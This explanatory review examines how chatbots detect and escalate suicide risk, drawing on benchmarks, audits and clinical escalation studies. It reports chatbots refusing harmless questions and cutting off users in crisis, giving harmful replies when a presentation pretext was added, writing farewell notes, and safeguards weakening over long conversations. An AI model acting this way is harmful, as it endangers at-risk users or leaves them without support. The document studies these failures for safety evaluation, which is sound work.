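The chatbots almost always responded to signs of risk in some way, but in about half of the ratings they didn't ask the follow-up question a clinician would have asked. This matters for a depression screener because a chatbot may tell everyone who sounds desperate to call a hotline without identifying who is in immediate danger.

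The 1.5% figure probably makes the chatbots look better than they are. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, warn against using the detection rating alone as a measure of accuracy. That rating also depends on how openly the simulated people spoke.

The clinicians agreed with each other fairly well, at 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The automated judge's agreement with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81. But the clinicians still disagreed about a quarter of the time, and the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the opposite ends of the rating scale. This is partly because the profession has no settled view of what a chatbot should do in these conversations.

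The judge also missed 15% to 23% of the cases that most clinicians had classed as high potential for harm, depending on which of four models did the judging. A chatbot could therefore get a good VERA-MH result despite a few serious failures, so someone still needs to read a sample of the transcripts.

The version from May 2026 has 100 simulated people instead of ten. Thirty each are at high, medium and low risk, and ten are at no risk. Belli and colleagues used it to test Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4, with two conversations per simulated person and a limit of 30 turns. They report separate ratings for each of the five areas and no overall score, so the models are harder to rank, but developers can see what to fix.

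VERA-MH evaluates only the chatbot's words, not crisis banners, pop-ups or any staff who might step in, so a company's actual product may be safer than the result suggests.

### Hints

Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* describes mPACT, a 2026 benchmark from the company Mpathic. Fifty licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, with a mix of explicit and subtle signs of risk. Mpathic tested how well six models detected, interpreted and responded to the risk.

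Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score, and GPT-5.2 stood out for avoiding harmful replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash also scored near the top, according to Mpathic's press release, which WBOC carried. GeekWire notes that no model was best at everything. All six did worse in a parallel test on eating disorders, where people presented dangerous habits as dieting or fitness.

Mpathic's accounts of the subtle cases differ slightly. Its co-founder Danielle Schlosser told Axios that almost all the models struggled with nuanced signs of risk. According to the company's press release, the models often recognised distress even when nobody stated the risk directly, but less consistently gave responses that would satisfy a clinician. Both accounts may be true, and the press release's account fits the VERA-MH results, in which chatbots usually reacted to risk but often didn't ask about it.

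Stamatis and colleagues' other tests also show how much depends on wording. One set of requests about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders is unmistakably dangerous, and GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 gave a safe reply to these every time, in 2,000 attempts each. Ash failed once. Then the researchers tried ten less blatant prompts on suicide and self-harm, written by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. They also tried adding a sentence that said the request was for a presentation:

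| Harmful replies | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original prompt** | 12% | 44% | 29% | 0.4% |
| **With the added sentence** | 13% | 54% | 23% | 10% |

Ash had the lowest rate of harmful replies in both rows, but adding one short excuse made its rate 25 times as high. A developer who tested only the first, blatant set would have concluded that all four models were nearly perfect.

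Real people can be harder to interpret than any of these prompts. Stamatis and colleagues describe an Ash user who invented a code of shapes and colours to refer to self-harm and the strength of the urge. When the user later wrote only in the code, the app's separate safety classifier didn't flag the messages because none explicitly mentioned self-harm. The conversational model had the user's explanation from earlier in the conversation, so it recognised the code and offered crisis resources.

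### Long conversations

Suppose someone mentions losing their job early in a conversation, says an hour later that they have found a new home for their dog, and then asks for help writing letters to their children. A friend who heard all this in one evening would be alarmed, but a filter that checks messages one at a time would probably let all three through, because each is ordinary by itself.

In November 2025, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that works on children's safety online, tested ChatGPT with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI as a teenager might use them. Saltz and Leibowicz report that the chatbots did better with explicit single messages but consistently failed when symptoms emerged gradually. According to the report, they missed the pattern because they processed messages independently.

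Safeguards that work at the start of a conversation can also weaken as it goes on. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, OpenAI has said that its safeguards become less reliable over long exchanges. A user's messages may gradually make the model's responses less cautious, whether or not the user intends this. Shankar and colleagues cite a study by Heston in which 88% of chatbots resumed a conversation after shutting it down because the user's suicidal statements were escalating.

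Axios' *Study* (2026) reports on a newer and much larger test, in which the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of AI models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Transluce found that leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly. But most were still too willing to help with suicide-related fiction and farewell notes when the user's distress should have been obvious.

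Transluce also found that replies increasingly mix helpful and harmful material. For example, a model may urge the user to seek support but still write the farewell note they requested. Older models were more likely to write the note without comment, which is worse. However, a test that checks only for a hotline number would count the mixed reply as a success.

These tests don't fully capture how people use chatbots. mPACT conversations end after 15 turns at most and VERA-MH conversations after 30, but real conversations can be much longer. VERA-MH also treats every conversation as the first, so it can't test whether a chatbot with memory detects that someone has been getting worse for a month.

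### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

Stamatis and colleagues also studied real users' conversations with Ash. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes the app, and the other two are at Northwestern University and New York University. The team took 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to let researchers use their data.

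Ash has two safeguards. The conversational model is trained to recognise risk and offer crisis resources in its replies. A separate classifier checks the user's messages, and if it confirms a risk, the app displays a banner with crisis services. The audit looked for conversations in which both safeguards missed a risk.

Clinicians would have needed a very long time to read 20,000 conversations, so the researchers screened them first with a language model. The model checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If it flagged a conversation that the app's classifier had not, two clinical psychologists read it, with a third to settle disagreements. The researchers required at least one flag in the four passes for September and at least three for December.

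| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conversations sampled** | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| **Flagged by the AI judge** | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| **Of these, already caught by the app's classifier** | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| **Sent to the psychologists** | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| **No risk, according to the psychologists** | 231 | 33 | 264 |
| **Risk, and Ash's reply gave crisis resources** | 42 | 35 | 77 |
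| **Risk, and no crisis resources** | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The published miss rate is 3/800, or 0.38%. All three missed cases involved self-harm with no sign of suicidal intent. In one, the user's last message was only "SH", which the psychologists took to mean self-harm. In another, Ash persuaded the user to promise to contact someone but gave no hotline number. In the third, Ash helped the user through an urge to self-harm, also without giving a number, and the user later left a grateful comment.

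The last two may not have been failures. They count as misses because the audit measured whether crisis resources appeared, and a clumsy reply with a phone number would count as a success by the same rule.

Dividing by all 800 conversations understates the miss rate, because the psychologists judged that 264 of them contained no risk. Excluding those gives 3 misses in 536, or 0.56%. The rate is still very low because Ash's own replies addressed the risk in 77 of the 80 conversations that the classifier missed. The classifier alone would have missed about 15%.

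A much bigger problem is that no clinician read the 19,200 conversations that the AI judge didn't flag. Any missed case among them isn't counted, which is why Stamatis and colleagues call their figure a lower bound. If one in a thousand of those conversations contained a risk that Ash also missed, the total number of misses would rise from three to 22. The AI judge is most likely to overlook vague or coded remarks, and Ash probably tends to overlook the same ones.

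The stricter rule for December could also have left misses undetected, since nobody reviewed conversations that the judge had flagged only once or twice. All three known misses came from September, when a single flag was enough to prompt a review. The paper's claim that Ash missed suicide risk in 0 of 20,000 conversations is therefore too strong, because nobody checked most of them and the great majority presumably involved no suicide risk.

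Clinicians could narrow the gap by reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations. If they read 1,000 and found no missed cases, the true rate of missed cases could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or about 58 in the 19,200. To rule out more than about six, they would have to read around 10,000 without finding one.

Stamatis and colleagues point out that Ash failed far more often in the simulated tests than in real use. Both results could be right, because they measure different things. The tests, run with the app's classifier switched off, count direct answers or harmful content in response to prompts that researchers wrote to provoke them. The audit counts missing crisis resources in everyday conversations.

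In *Chatbot Safety*, Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist and former head of the US National Institute of Mental Health, calls the audit reassuring. He too describes the result as a lower bound, and he adds that there is little evidence that displaying a hotline number works. In the only study of uptake he mentions, about a third of users said they would follow through, but nobody checked whether they called. A chatbot can therefore succeed by the audit's measure without the person getting help.

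The results also apply only to Ash. They don't show how often a general-purpose chatbot misses suicide risk, and they may not hold for people who are more severely ill than the app's usual users, such as those who have just left a psychiatric hospital.

### When the crisis script gets in the way

A chatbot could avoid missing any suicide risk by giving a hotline number and ending the conversation whenever a user mentions death. This would protect the company from some embarrassing transcripts, but it could leave the user worse off.

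Collins and colleagues, cited by Shankar and colleagues, documented safety measures that harmed users by cutting off therapeutic conversations at critical moments. Santos and colleagues tested six chatbots with 180 prompts, according to Sentio's *Original Research*. Saltz and Leibowicz report that few of the chatbots consistently gave practical support or kept the conversation open. Clinicians try to encourage a person to keep talking as signs of suicide risk increase, but a study by Judd and colleagues, also cited by Saltz and Leibowicz, found that the open-source model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to do so.

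Refusing harmless questions can also cause harm. In the RAND study, ChatGPT wouldn't directly answer a question about the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* cites a study in which only 4% of replies to questions about suicide contained evidence-based prevention content, which the review describes as a possible sign of excessive caution. It also cites research in which chatbots sometimes offered crisis resources in lower-risk cases while missing more obvious high-risk ones.

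Some people have good reasons to avoid a hotline. Saltz and Leibowicz mention fear of a police visit or of being hospitalized involuntarily. Someone who tells a chatbot about their suicidal thoughts and gets only a number they are afraid to call may conclude that honesty was a mistake. Saltz and Leibowicz say that abandoning a user in a crisis may itself be a harm, and that a hotline number alone is not a safety plan. Clinicians write a safety plan with the patient, covering warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and how to make the surroundings safer.

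Companies respond differently to suicide risk. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, Google's policy is for Gemini to redirect the user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation when a message very probably concerns suicide or self-harm. OpenAI has ChatGPT express empathy, suggest grounding exercises (which direct attention to one's immediate surroundings), and point the user to professional help. Neither approach has been shown to save more lives than the other.

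Overreaction is likely to be a bigger problem for general-purpose chatbots, because so few of their users are at risk. OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% is about 1,500 in every million weekly users. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people at risk and nearly 10,000 who were not. Asking those 10,000 a gentle question would do little harm, but an abrupt refusal would annoy many of them and may make some more guarded the next time they feel low.

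Under VERA-MH's criteria, failing to recognise risk has high potential for harm, while flagging risk where there is none is only suboptimal. That seems right for a chatbot that responds to a possible risk by asking a question, but less so for one that ends the conversation. The Ash audit didn't measure false alarms by the app's classifier. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that false alarms do much less harm in an app than in a clinic, where they can put someone in hospital.

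### Who writes the tests?

Most of the larger tests come from organisations with a stake in the results:

| Test | Who made it | Their interest |
|---|---|---|
| **VERA-MH** | Spring Health | Provides mental health care |
| **mPACT** | Mpathic | AI companies pay it for advice on their models |
| **Ash audit** | Mostly Slingshot AI staff | Makes Ash |
| **Transluce's simulations** | A nonprofit | Relied on AI companies for information about users |

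Slingshot's role in the study doesn't make the results wrong. The company has access to conversations that outsiders can't get, and it published its three misses in enough detail for readers to judge them. But a company that tests its own product also chooses the competitors and defines what counts as a failure. Stamatis and colleagues compared Ash with three OpenAI models, none of which is built for mental health support. An independent team might have included a rival mental health app.

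Spring Health has made its code public, so others can check its work. Belli and colleagues estimate that testing one company's model costs about $220, which a university or a journalist could afford. But each run uses the same 100 simulated people in new conversations, so a company could train its model to do well with those people or publish only its best run.

In March 2026, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include AI companies, held a workshop on the subject at OpenAI's offices in New York. Saltz and Leibowicz report that participants broadly agreed that companies shouldn't only grade their own systems by their own criteria. Participants also proposed that a trusted third party store sensitive conversations and give researchers access to them.

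### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

Researchers can run thousands of simulated conversations before a model's release, without involving anyone in danger. But a chatbot that recognises suicide risk in a simulated user may not recognise it in a real one.

Early versions of VERA-MH's simulated users wrote long, grammatical paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely. Spring Health told later versions to write more briefly and to leave if they didn't think they would learn anything more. Many then ended the conversation in apparent frustration, which sounds more like real life. The clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study rated how realistically the users communicated at a median of 3 out of 5, and how realistically they presented as people with mental health problems at a median of 4.

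The simulated users were also poor at holding back. Bentley and colleagues told each one to disclose suicidal thoughts to a low, moderate or high degree. Clinicians' ratings of the conversations matched the instruction only 36.5% of the time, close to the one-third expected from random guessing among three levels. Most mismatches were off by only one level, but the test didn't separate open users very well from guarded ones, whom a chatbot is most likely to miss.

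Even the realism ratings are hard to interpret because, as Belli and colleagues point out, clinicians are used to how people talk in therapy, and people write to chatbots more directly. The simulated people mostly reflect the United States. The test exists only in English, so it can't show whether a chatbot would recognise indirect references to suicide in other languages.

Transluce tried to make its simulated users more lifelike by using anonymised patterns from real chats. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' conversations and shared only the patterns with Transluce. This is probably the best compromise available while the conversations stay private. But outsiders still have to trust that the patterns are representative, and the scans miss any distress that the companies' software doesn't detect.

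## What happens after a flag, and how much can clinicians do?

Clinicians can respond to a chatbot's alert within minutes, but they often can't reach the person who triggered it. The most detailed evidence comes from *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, the October 2026 study of the mental health chatbot Sona. On average, clinicians first tried to contact people about 11 minutes after an alert. They reached 31% of those who triggered an alert in one group of users and 42% in another.

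### From an alert to a follow-up

Escalation means the steps that carry a flagged case from software to a person who can assess and help. Sona's procedure includes nearly every step that a service might need:

1. Any answer above "not at all" on item 9 triggers an alert. In the second phase of the study, a language model that read the conversations could trigger one too.
2. After an item 9 alert, the app tells the user that someone from the team will be in touch, and shows a 24-hour crisis line.
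3. A notification appears in the clinical team's Slack channel. The first clinician to take the case marks it with an "eyes" emoji, so that colleagues know someone is dealing with it.
4. The clinician phones the user. If nobody answers, the clinician emails a list of resources and tries up to three more calls over the next three days.
5. Once in contact, the clinician goes through the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ), four questions about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts. Anyone who answers yes to one of them gets a fifth question, about whether they are having such thoughts right now.
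6. A positive result leads to a longer safety assessment and, where it would help, a safety plan that the clinician and the user write together.
7. The clinician suggests local services from a list for the user's state.
8. If the danger is immediate, the clinician tries to keep the person on the phone while a colleague calls their emergency contact. The clinician can arrange transport to an emergency department, or request a welfare check if nobody can confirm that the person is safe.
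9. A month later, users fill in the PHQ-9 again. Clinicians repeat the ASQ with people they assessed before and with anyone who reports suicidal thoughts this time.

Few mental health chatbots have anything like this. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, reviewed studies of 21 of them, and most of the studies reported no human monitoring while people used the chatbot. In a crisis, the chatbots usually referred the user to a helpline. An early version of HopeBot, the PHQ-9 chatbot, answered simulated suicidal messages with generic assurances instead.

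A service also needs a rule for deciding which alerts go to a person. *Considering patient safety in autonomous e-mental health systems* proposes detecting possible risks first, then separately deciding whether they are serious enough for human care. If no questionnaire threshold exists, the software checks how long the problem has lasted, how severe it is and whether it is getting worse, and refers the user if at least two of these are concerning. Sona's designers left the judgment of seriousness to clinicians, so even the mildest positive answer to item 9 led to a phone call.

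### Whom Sona's clinicians reached

The researchers recruited American adults through two online platforms for research participants. The first phase, in April 2026, was open to people with a job or health insurance, whatever their symptoms. The second, in July, also required at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, because the researchers wanted enough conversations about suicide to study. Alerts in the first phase came from the PHQ-9 at the start. In the second phase, they came from the PHQ-9 and from conversations over 30 days.

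| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **People screened** | 624 | 650 |
| **People who triggered an alert** | 81 (13%) | 172 (26%) |
| **Of these, people clinicians reached** | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |
| **People who completed the ASQ** | 22 | 53 |
| **People in acute danger, according to the ASQ** | 0 | 1 |

Clinicians began using text messages in phase 2, and these seem to have helped, accounting for 28 of their 98 successful contacts. But the rise from 31% to 42% overstates the improvement, because people in phase 2 could trigger several alerts, and each alert gave clinicians another chance to reach them. Clinicians succeeded after 98 of 284 alerts, or 35%, only slightly better than in phase 1. Email hardly worked, with replies from two of the 56 people who got only an email in phase 1.

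The average delay before the first attempt at contact was 11.2 minutes in phase 1 and 11.5 minutes in phase 2, but the researchers could calculate it for only 91 of the 284 alerts in phase 2. The longest of these delays was 58 minutes, so the average can't include any alert that waited overnight or over a weekend.

The clinicians completed 71 ASQ assessments in phase 2, some of them repeats with the same people. Thirty were negative, 40 were positive but not acute, and one was acute. The negative results mean that many calls went to people who needed little urgent help. The alerts for these people weren't necessarily mistakes, because item 9 also picks up a passive wish to be dead. Fifteen people wrote a safety plan, about 9% of the 172 who had triggered an alert.

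Of the people the clinicians reached, 18 of 25 in phase 1 and 44 of 73 in phase 2 already had professional help. The researchers suggest that involving a person's existing therapist may be better than sending the person to emergency services. This seems sensible, but users would have to name their therapist and agree to the contact in advance.

The study can't show whether a call made anyone safer, because it had no comparison group and suicidal thoughts come and go. Of the 83 people who reported such thoughts at the start of phase 2 and filled in the questionnaire again a month later, 45 no longer reported them, but some of those 45 would have felt better without any call.

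Seven people who had triggered alerts gave interviews. They generally liked hearing from a human, and one said it felt good to know that people were concerned. Several were surprised by the call, even though they remembered the app warning them that a clinician might call. One was uneasy about giving an emergency contact's number to a stranger on the phone. Participants suggested putting the warning on its own page at sign-up, where people would notice it. The interviews covered only people whom clinicians had reached, so they don't explain why the others didn't answer.

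### The acute case

The one person in acute danger had reported suicidal thoughts on the first questionnaire. Clinicians phoned, emailed and texted at the time but got no reply. A month later, the follow-up questionnaire triggered another alert. The person again didn't answer the phone but did reply to texts, and told the clinician that they were currently having suicidal thoughts and had made concrete plans.

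The person declined the safety assessment and the safety plan. The clinician sent crisis resources, tried to reach their emergency contact without success, and then asked the county's mental health crisis service for a welfare check. The crisis service worked with local police, who visited the person. The person told the police that they did not intend to end their life, received information about local services, and did not go to an emergency department. The county service followed up later.

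The procedure worked on the second attempt, but the software had flagged this person a month earlier, and nobody knows how much danger they were in then. By the end of phase 2, clinicians had still not reached 99 other people. If this group resembled the 53 people who completed the ASQ, about two of them would have been in acute danger. But the groups may differ, because someone who avoids a clinician's call may be busy and fairly well, or may be hiding a suicide plan.

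### Unreachable by phone, but still chatting

Many of the people who never answered clinicians were still using the app. Of the 155 people clinicians could not reach across both phases, 103 had at least one more conversation with Sona, for a total of 990 more conversations. In phase 1, 17 of the 56 unreached people were still active at least 30 days after the alert.

The researchers caution that continued use doesn't show that someone is safe, but it does show that the app could still contact them. When such a person next opens the app, the chatbot could ask whether they had seen the clinician's message, offer a text conversation instead of a call, or ask the ASQ questions itself. The researchers propose studying such prompts. An automated ASQ would need its own testing first, because people may answer software differently than they would answer a clinician.

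Clare, one of the chatbots in the review by Olisaeloka and colleagues, blocks further use when it detects a safety concern and directs the person to crisis services. This prevents the chatbot from saying anything harmful, but a person who doesn't call the crisis service is left without the only support they were using.

Sona warned users before the questionnaire that a worrying answer could lead to a phone call, which may have discouraged some people from answering honestly. Someone who dreaded the call could choose "not at all". The researchers acknowledge this, and suggest that reserving calls for the more serious disclosures might reduce both underreporting and avoidance.

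They also describe a version in which everyone answers the ASQ in the app and a clinician immediately calls only those who report current suicidal thoughts. Others who screened positive would get safety planning resources, and the service would contact their therapist if they had one. In phase 2 this would have replaced hundreds of calls with very few, but it would depend heavily on people answering the fifth question truthfully. *Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression*, which describes a system with similar levels of response, warns that patients may not answer direct questions about suicide truthfully. Its software therefore also looks for other risk factors in what they say.

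### How good was the software that read the conversations?

In phase 2, Sona was supposed to respond to suicidal thoughts during the conversation and to ask a direct question when several indirect signs appeared together. A separate classifier, built on the language model Claude Opus 4.7, then processed the whole transcript along with summaries of up to five earlier conversations. It could raise an alert only if the latest conversation contained evidence of risk.

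The researchers tested this classifier on conversations from CRADLE-Dialogue, a collection that four clinical experts had labelled. The classifier flagged all 58 conversations in which the experts had found ongoing, active suicidal thoughts, and two of the 309 that contained neither a crisis nor any lesser warning sign.

These results are excellent, but the test left out the hardest cases, which are conversations with ambiguous signs, such as a remark about being a burden. The miss rate was also measured on only 58 conversations, so a true rate of about 6% remains plausible. Two false alarms in 309 harmless conversations would mean about 6,500 in every million.

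Clinicians also looked for missed cases in the study itself and found none, but they read only the conversations of people who had triggered an alert or reported suicidal thoughts on item 9. Any case missed by both the alerts and item 9 would be among the other 478 people in phase 2. The audit of 20,000 conversations with the chatbot Ash had the same weakness, and the Sona researchers accept that they can't calculate a miss rate from their data.

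Another limitation is that the classifier worked only on finished conversations, so the clinical team would not learn of a disclosure until the chat had ended. If someone mentioned suicide early in an hour-long chat, the team's 11 minutes would begin only after the hour was over. Until then, the person would have only the chatbot and any crisis numbers it gave.

The clinical team also didn't work at weekends, though in phase 2 it covered 24 hours a day on weekdays. The app offered the PHQ-9 during those hours, but conversations were harder to schedule, and eight of the 50 conversational alerts came at a weekend. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that use of another chatbot, Therabot, rose at times such as the middle of the night. If a service staffs its alerts only in office hours, no clinician will be available to respond at times when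 some users most need help.

### The workload

In 30 days, 650 users triggered 50 conversational alerts. At the same rate, a million users would trigger about 77,000 a month. If each alert took half an hour, including unanswered calls and notes, the service would need about 240 full-time clinicians to handle them. Alerts from item 9 would add another 360,000 a month.

A typical app would probably have a lower rate of alerts, because the researchers had selected people with symptoms for this phase. But nearly all the participants had jobs, and employed people have a lower risk of suicide on average. A service for people who are out of work or severely ill might get more alerts per user.

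Clinicians have some alerts to review even when a chatbot's users are chosen for low risk. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week pilot of a chatbot by Spring Health, the company behind the VERA-MH safety test. The pilot excluded anyone who had reported thoughts of suicide or self-harm in the previous two weeks, had a serious mental illness, or was already seeing a therapist. Ten of the 125 users (8%) still triggered an alert. A clinician reviewed every flagged transcript within two hours, and none of the ten users needed a phone call.

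Half of those alerts were for possible self-harm, but the messages mentioned death in some other connection, such as a panic attack or the loss of a relative, or described a risk factor such as feeling like a burden. The developers deliberately made the classifier very sensitive, which is reasonable for a first test. But a million similar users would produce 80,000 alerts in two weeks, perhaps none of which would call for outreach.

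A lack of alerts can be just as hard to interpret. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a small trial of a therapy chatbot for students, had therapists on hand to respond to alerts, but there were no alerts. This could mean that no student was at risk, that students at risk didn't mention it, or that the software missed it.

For a general-purpose chatbot with a billion users, OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% would mean 1.5 million people a week. Spending half an hour on each would take nearly 19,000 full-time workers, not counting time spent on false alarms. No company is likely to offer calls from clinicians on that scale, so most of these users will get an automated reply and a phone number.

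### Therabot, where staff read everything

Staff supervised every conversation in the 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as one that gave medical advice (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*).

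The trial had 210 participants, including a comparison group on a waiting list. If half had the chatbot, they sent roughly 27,000 messages at the reported average of 260 each. On that estimate, staff acted about once for every thousand messages they read.

National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that trained staff checked each of Therabot's replies only after it had been sent, and contacted the participant if something was wrong. A participant could therefore read a bad answer before anyone corrected it.

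According to Crisis Now, Therabot responded to a high-risk conversation in three ways. The chatbot kept talking and tried to help, a flashing button offered a direct connection to crisis lines or the emergency number, and a staff member called or texted to assess the person. With this design, users don't have to choose between the chatbot and a human, and staff still contact those who ignore the button.

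Reading every conversation has a big advantage over Sona's approach, because staff can find cases that the classifier missed. But Olisaeloka and colleagues think this is unlikely to work outside a trial, and suggest having software choose which conversations people review. This takes much less staff time, but reviewers won't see the cases that the software misses. A reasonable compromise would be to also read a random sample of the unflagged conversations, as suggested for the Ash audit.

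### When the chatbot belongs to a clinic

Escalation is easier when a clinician is going to see the person anyway. This is the case with Limbic Access, the self-referral chatbot described earlier, which NHS Talking Therapies services in England use on their websites. Its symptom questions, which include the PHQ-9, are optional, but *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023) found that about 97% of people answered them.

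The service uses PHQ-9 answers to decide how long an appointment to book, and a clinician then assesses the person even if their score is low. If the questionnaire misses someone's depression, the clinician may still find it. The same error in a stand-alone app may leave the person with only a reassuring score.

*AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* (Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that screens for emergencies. If someone reports a high acute risk, such as an intention to end their life, the chatbot immediately directs them to emergency services and sends the service a "crisis alert". The clinician's report also shows the person's risk level near the top.

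The evidence that Limbic helps comes from a large study but is not very strong. Rollwage and colleagues compared 21,568 patients who had used the chatbot with 43,294 who had come by other routes. The chatbot group had better recovery rates, as well as the shorter assessments and waits already mentioned. But patients weren't assigned to a route at random, and the researchers had no demographic details for the comparison group. Several of the researchers work for Limbic. The study also didn't measure how quickly anyone answered a crisis alert, which matters most for a person in danger.

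A clinic's waiting list can delay help too. Rollwage and colleagues cite figures from 2021–22 showing that 9% of patients waited more than six weeks for an assessment and 31% of referrals dropped out before starting treatment. A chatbot that makes referral easier may lengthen the queue. *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19* cites research by Habicht and colleagues in which a chatbot increased referrals, particularly among minorities such as bisexual and non-binary people. The increase is good if the service can see the extra patients.

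MindSpot, an older Australian service, suggests what a well-staffed online system can achieve. It assesses people through online questionnaires, and therapists follow up by phone. *Procedures for risk management and a review of crisis referrals* (Nielssen, Dear and colleagues, 2015) covers a year in which 9,061 people completed an assessment. About a quarter (2,366) reported suicidal thoughts, and 213 reported a plan or an intention to act.

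Therapists contacted all 213 by phone. Most patients agreed a safety plan naming at least three people or services they would turn to. The therapists urgently referred 51 people, or 0.6% of everyone assessed, to local care. In three cases they notified the police, and in one they called an ambulance. For the rest, they found a local service or doctor, confirmed that it had received the referral, and checked that it had contacted the patient or intended to. Each urgent referral took about three hours of staff time.

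MindSpot reached everyone while Sona's clinicians reached fewer than half, perhaps because MindSpot's users were more willing to be contacted. They had come for help, and MindSpot's terms said that staff would phone if they were worried about someone's safety, even if the person had asked for email only. Sona's users had signed up for a research study of a wellness app. MindSpot's figure also covers only people who reported a plan or intention, while Sona's includes everyone with even occasional passive thoughts. If a company wants people to answer the phone in a crisis, it may have to offer them something they recognise as care beforehand.

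### Crisis lines, parents and trusted contacts

General-purpose chatbots have mostly referred users to crisis lines, but some now notify people the user knows. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI planned to notify parents and that Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, had introduced similar parental controls in March 2025.

OpenAI launched its version that September. A parent and a teenager must first link their accounts. If the software detects that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of trained reviewers looks at the case. If they see signs of acute distress, the company contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) accepts that the company will sometimes raise a false alarm, and says it would rather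 do that than stay silent.

Adults got a similar option in May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user can nominate another adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then aim to decide within an hour whether to send a notice. The notice says that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in, but doesn't include any of the conversation.

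Withholding the transcript protects the user's privacy, but the contact then has to judge how serious the situation is without knowing whether the user described a plan or a passing thought. The notice links to advice on how to talk to the user, which may help. This differs from Sona's response because no clinician assesses the user. The contact has to do that or persuade the user to see someone who can.

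Few people may ever benefit from the feature. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a reporter and a producer tried to find out how ChatGPT tells people about it. The producer opened a new account and saw no mention of it. When she asked the voice version about it, it suggested she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption had been good but gave no figures. The company also said the feature doesn't yet work in voice conversations, and that ChatGPT may suggest setting it up when a user seems to be in distress.

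By then it may be too late, since the contact has to accept before the feature works. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that ideally all users would be offered the feature before any emergency. If only 5% of people at risk had set it up, even perfect detection would alert contacts for at most one in 20 of them.

The people who most need a contact may be the least willing to name one. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others. Those who already talk about their suicidal thoughts seem more open to naming someone. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist whose organisation runs support groups for such people, said that members had asked to be able to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

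Notifying parents is a harder problem, because a teenager doesn't choose them. A parent is the right person to call for many teenagers, but a notice could make things worse for one who is afraid of a parent or distressed about something the parent doesn't know. Reviewers who see a single conversation may not be able to tell whether a notice would help or harm.

### Tired reviewers and trusting ones

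Human review adds safety only if the reviewer pays attention. One threat is alert fatigue, in which people who see many false alerts start to skim or ignore them. Brooke Trainum, a speaker at the November 2025 meeting of FDA advisers, noted that this often happens with frequent alerts, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

The Sona figures show how easily clinicians could come to expect that the next alert won't be an acute case. If one acute case in 71 assessments is typical, a clinician who completed ten ASQ assessments a day would meet one about every seven working days. Most days would bring unanswered calls and people already in treatment.

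Sona's system kept reminding clinicians about each alert until they recorded an outcome, and all 365 alerts across the two phases had one. Such reminders help prevent cases from being forgotten, but they don't show how carefully anyone handled them, and they would add to the notifications on a busy service. A manager could check reviewers' attention more directly by adding a few realistic test cases to the queue and seeing how they handle them.

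Automation bias, or too much trust in the software, may also lead a clinician to ask fewer questions about suicide when a report gives a patient's risk as low. If the patient had understated their suicidal thoughts to the chatbot, the shorter interview would then seem to confirm the chatbot's result.

In the survey by Mircea and colleagues, 131 clinicians from nine English services said that assessments felt easier and less stressful when they had Limbic's report. They were comparing the two kinds of assessment from memory, and the researchers didn't check whether assessments with the report were more accurate. Less stress could make clinicians more attentive, but it could also mean they were leaving more of the work to the software. Researchers could test this by giving clinicians reports with deliberately wrong risk levels, using actors as patients, and counting how often the clinicians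 noticed the errors.

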